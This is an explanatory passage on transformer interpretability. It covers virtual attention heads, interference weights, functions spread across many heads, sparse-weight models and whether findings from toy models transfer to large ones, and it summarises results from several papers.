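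Take the prompt "Ana is here and she speaks". In a one-layer model, a head that attends to "she" can only add the column for "she", which has no reason to favour French. In a two-layer model, a first-layer head may already have copied information about Ana to the position of "she". If that head's attention weight on "Ana" is α, a second-layer head that attends to "she" receives

embedding of "she" + α × (first output-value matrix × embedding of "Ana")

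plus whatever the other first-layer heads wrote there. The second head then adds its usual column for "she" and, scaled by α, the column for "Ana" from a different table:

unembedding × second output-value matrix × first output-value matrix × embedding

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its effect does not appear in either head's own table.

If we hold the attention patterns fixed, we can count the paths from input to output by multiplying out the layers:

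logits = unembedding × (1 + second-layer heads) × (1 + first-layer heads) × embedding

The 1 in each bracket is the path that bypasses the layer. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two heads, for a total of 169. A one-layer model has 13. Each further layer multiplies the number by 13, so a 12-layer model has about 23 trillion paths. Most of them may contribute almost nothing, but we can't tell which ones matter from the tables of single heads.

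The attention patterns also depend on earlier layers. In the second layer, the query and the key are each a sum of 13 contributions, so a single attention score has 169 parts. Induction relies on this dependence, because the second-layer head uses the first layer's record of the token before each position as its keys.

In the task with two names, a one-layer model with one head could only guess between the names. The published version of *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reports that a two-layer model with one head per layer performs about as well as a model with several heads. The two layers work together mainly through queries and keys, which the output-value tables leave out.

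### Feedforward layers

Most transformers also have feedforward layers, and the expansion into paths doesn't work with these layers. A feedforward neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose its output is the amount by which that sum exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. Two tokens that contribute 1 each then have no effect separately, but together they produce an output of 1. A table with one column per token can't represent this effect. Because a feedforward layer can, adding one after the attention layer lets the model handle Ana's and Ben's shifts, which no output-value table can do.

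### Functions shared between heads

Several heads may also share one function. The one-layer model in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* receives two of four signal tokens, which we can call 1, 2, 3 and 4, and has to give an answer that depends on the pair. The trained model has two heads. Each ranks the four tokens and attends almost entirely to the highest-ranked one in the text. The first head's ranking is 2, 3, 4, 1 and the second head's is 1, 4, 3, 2. If the text contains 3 and 4, the heads do the following:

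| | Attends to | Token that must be absent | Raises the answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 and 1, 3 and 3, 3 and 4 |
| Head 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 and 2, 4 and 3, 4 and 4 |

Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets a boost from both heads. Someone reading just one head's table would see several answers and no reason to prefer the right one.

The post presents this as superposition, but a commenter pointed out that a single head of width 4 or more could solve the task. One of the authors later agreed that heads can share work and interfere with each other without being in superposition in the strict sense, which requires more functions than the model has room for. A model may therefore spread a function over several heads even when it has room to keep it in one. Two heads of width 1 also solved the task, and lack of room is a more plausible explanation in that case.

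*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* adds that a single head may take part in several computations. One response is to stop using the model's own heads as units. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for an attention layer that has thousands of heads. Each head has a one-dimensional output, and only a few heads are active at a time.

### Large entries without a function

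Individual entries can also mislead, because embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Suppose a model has to store three tokens in two dimensions, and each token should raise only its own logit. The best it can do is place the three vectors 120 degrees apart. The table of their dot products then has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. The −½ entries serve no purpose and appear only because three vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other.

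Olah, Turner and Conerly call such entries interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), a note they describe as very preliminary. They trained a small model with 100 features in 20 dimensions from two different random seeds. The useful entries were clearly positive both times, while the interference entries in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference entries overlapped in size, so a size threshold could not separate them.

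A year later, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found interference in a one-layer model trained on real text and code. The model has four heads, a feedforward layer, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The researchers approximated the feedforward layer with more readable features and then wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights.

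On the path that bypasses attention, the largest weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only worsen the model's predictions on that data. Output-value tables are also products of matrices that pass through the same low-dimensional vectors, so they can contain similar harmful entries.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the output probabilities. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether removing the weight raises or lowers the loss. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more. But large weights are not always misleading, since the largest weights for a feature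 that responds to Chinese text were among the most useful.

Pruning still left tens of millions of weights. Nearly half of the sampled weights lowered the loss at least slightly, so the researchers suspect that a sparse description would need units other than tokens and features.

Using the training loss to identify interference can also fail, as it does in the small facts-and-implications case. In the separate-matrix table, Carla's entry for French is 2/3. The only training prompt that includes Carla is "Carla lives in", where French is a wrong answer, so removing the entry would slightly lower the training loss. By this test the entry is interference, even though it produces the right answer to "Carla speaks". A filter based on training loss could therefore remove the entries that let a model answer unseen combinations.

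### Inferring what heads do from their tables

Despite these problems, the simple table works surprisingly well for some heads. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) computed it for every head in six language models with up to 70 billion parameters, treating each head as if it received bare embeddings and wrote directly to the logits.

They then looked for 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of word pairs, such as France and Paris, for which the second word's entry is among the highest in the first word's column. For most relations and models, this meant the top 10 entries, or the top 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head that scored 15% or more counted as implementing the relation.

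To check the scores, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which words each head promoted at the last position. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores and these results had a correlation of 0.85 across heads for the country-to-capital relation. For country to language, the correlation was 0.76 when they made each head attend only to the country's name, and 0.62 when they left its attention unchanged. For word to last letter, the correlation was 0.67 with attention restricted to the word and 0.36 without the restriction. What some heads do therefore depends on the context, which the table leaves out.

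They also removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and tested the model on questions that need it. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | All heads present | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, then 90% |
| Language of a country | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89%, then 89% |
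| Year after a given year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, then 79% |
| Comparative of an adjective | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, then 63% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, then 88% |

This is strong evidence that the tables identify heads the model needs, especially for capitals and languages, where performance on other tasks did not drop. But the researchers removed up to 150 heads at a time, so the result applies to groups of heads. Accuracy often dropped less in the Llama models.

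The method also recovered all the name-copying heads that earlier work had found in GPT-2 small, along with 25 similar heads that the earlier work had not reported. It works less well in early layers. Elhelo and Geva asked GPT-4o to describe the most prominent entries of each head in two models. GPT-4o found a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but for only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Early heads probably compute features that later layers use, and these features need not correspond to any output word.

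Large models therefore have blocks that link countries to languages. The experiment doesn't show whether they fill in such blocks for pairs missing from training, because Elhelo and Geva withheld no pairs and looked only for relations the models might have learned in pretraining.

### Splitting the matrices into smaller parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses units smaller than heads that can extend across several of them. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

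W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A singular value decomposition has the same form, but this method can use more parts than there are dimensions, and training chooses the parts so that only a few matter at any position in the text. A part counts as unimportant at a position only if we can weaken or remove it, together with any combination of other unimportant parts, without changing the output. The method can't try every combination, so it also searches for the ones that change the output most. If two parts cancel each other, removing only one changes the output, so both count as important.

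The researchers applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were used and an average of 205 mattered at any one position. Keeping only the important parts raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging combinations but failed badly against a longer one. It therefore captures much, but not all, of what the model does.

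Each query and key part in the second attention layer belonged to more than one head. One query part and one key part together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention in all of those heads.

To find out whether these heads also carry the same information, the researchers compared the directions that each output-value matrix W reads and writes. Two matrices might look similar because of directions that the model never uses, so they first weighted the directions by how much the data vary along them:

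1. Collect the vectors that enter the layer and subtract their average. Find the directions along which they vary (the columns of Z) and the amount of variation along each (the diagonal of S).
2. Compute V = W Z S. Directions with a lot of variation now count for more, and directions without any drop out.
3. Use VᵀV to describe what the head reads and VVᵀ to describe what it writes.
4. For two heads a and b, compare the resulting matrices M_a and M_b:

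similarity = ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖)

The numerator sums the products of matching entries, and the denominator uses Frobenius norms. The similarity is 1 if the matrices are proportional and 0 if the heads use entirely separate directions. Two random heads of this size would score about 0.14 without the weighting. The researchers used simulation to estimate the chance level with the weighting included.

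The heads that attend to recent tokens read from directions that overlap about as much as expected by chance or slightly less, and write to directions that overlap about as much as expected by chance or slightly more. The paper treats this as weak evidence that the heads attend to the same tokens but carry different information. If so, the table for any one head would show only part of what the layer takes from those tokens.

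### A circuit with dozens of heads

The most detailed account of a function spread over many heads is by Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters short lists of sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The models then had to label a new sentence. To trace the computation, the researchers moved internal values between pairs of prompts that differed in only one place, and disabled groups of heads. In Qwen3-4B, these groups do most of the work:

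| Group | Size and position | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | about 20 heads in the middle layers | copy the class of each sentence to the label after it |
| Readers | about 90 heads in the upper layers | attend to labels whose sentences match the class of the new one, and collect those labels |
| Copiers | heads in the last six layers | turn the collected labels into logits |
| Brakes | 24 heads in the upper layers | lower the logit of the most recent label |

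Another signal controls whether the readers favour a label. If no label has occurred twice, they attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favour none.

No single head is essential. Disabling one reader lowered the margin between the labels by at most 0.09 nats, but disabling 20 together lowered it by 0.74, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Gao and Gao explain this with a limit on what a head can add to the margin directly:

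contribution ≤ attention × ‖W Δv‖ × ‖w‖ / ρ

Here W is the head's output-value matrix, Δv is the difference between the vectors at the two labels' positions, w is the unembedding direction that separates the labels, and ρ is the scale factor from the final normalisation. The expression is the margin formula for one head, with the product of the vectors' lengths in place of their dot product, so it gives the largest possible value.

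In Qwen, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Switching the new sentence to the other class changed the margin by about 1.3 nats. A head can go from +0.2 to −0.2, so this change needs at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads accounted for half of the change and 46 for 80%.

The researchers measured the ceiling of 0.2 rather than deriving it from the weights, and one prediction based on it did poorly. Disabling the seven copiers that contributed most should have reduced a margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It reduced the margin by 0.16 nats, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

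Searching this model for one head with one informative block is therefore unlikely to work. The labels are arbitrary, so the link between pleasant sentences and "foo" exists only in the prompt, and no fixed block can contain it. The blocks that copy "foo" to the output each supply only a small share of the margin, so we would have to add up dozens of tables, weighted by attention. The sum would still undercount the readers' effect, because most of it passes through the copiers. When the class of the new sentence changed, the last six attention layers directly moved the margin by 1.12 nats, and the readers' layers directly moved it by 0.36.

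But some steps are much more concentrated. Two heads carried 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. When the researchers swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, three of 72 groups of value vectors carried about half the effect. We therefore have to measure how widely a function is spread across a model before deciding whether to study single heads.

### Training models to be readable

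Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one concept over many parts.

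For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target, with every part of the model outside the circuit fixed at its average value. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense ones, where almost all weights are nonzero. Removing a circuit from a sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

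One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, and the sign of another's activation depends on whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network.

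Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, causing the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

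The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest dense ones.

They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between their internal states. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change back to the dense model, that model became much more likely to use the other kind of mark. A similar test on line endings had a weaker effect.

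*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, tested whether short rules could explain where single weights matter. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On fresh text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation. The test covered only feedforward weights, so it provides no evidence about output-value matrices.

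A small, readable circuit may also fail to reflect how the model computes its answers. Turner and colleagues report that this happened with some circuits when Drori repeated the sparse training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test.

### Do findings from small models transfer?

Small models are simple enough to follow completely, and they also supply hypotheses about large ones. Olah and colleagues measured interference in an artificial task by its effect on the loss, and the same measure then identified the link from "IN" to "utions" in a model trained on text. The best example of transfer is induction, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in two-layer attention-only models. The readers in Qwen are closely related to induction heads, but they match the class of a sentence instead of an exact token. When Gao and Gao trained a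 small transformer from scratch on their task, it developed the same parts as the large models.

However, their small transformer developed the gate only if training penalised retrieval, so they would have inferred a different circuit from a different training setup. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show this dependence more systematically in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with feedforward layers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. With few chains, the model memorised them, using a circuit that needed both attention layers and both feedforward layers. With many chains, it learned an induction circuit that also worked on new chains. With an intermediate number, it first learned the induction circuit and later replaced it with the memorising one. A researcher who examined one trained model would have found only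 one of these mechanisms, depending on the number of chains and the length of training.

A toy result can also come from a mistake in the setup. One small model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which would have been superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

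These cases support using small models to find out what a transformer can do and what to look for in a larger one. They don't justify assuming that a large model solves the same problem in the same way, especially if the small one was trained on a single narrow task such as facts and implications. To find out whether a large model relies on a test-implication block, a researcher would have to edit the block in the tables of many heads at once.
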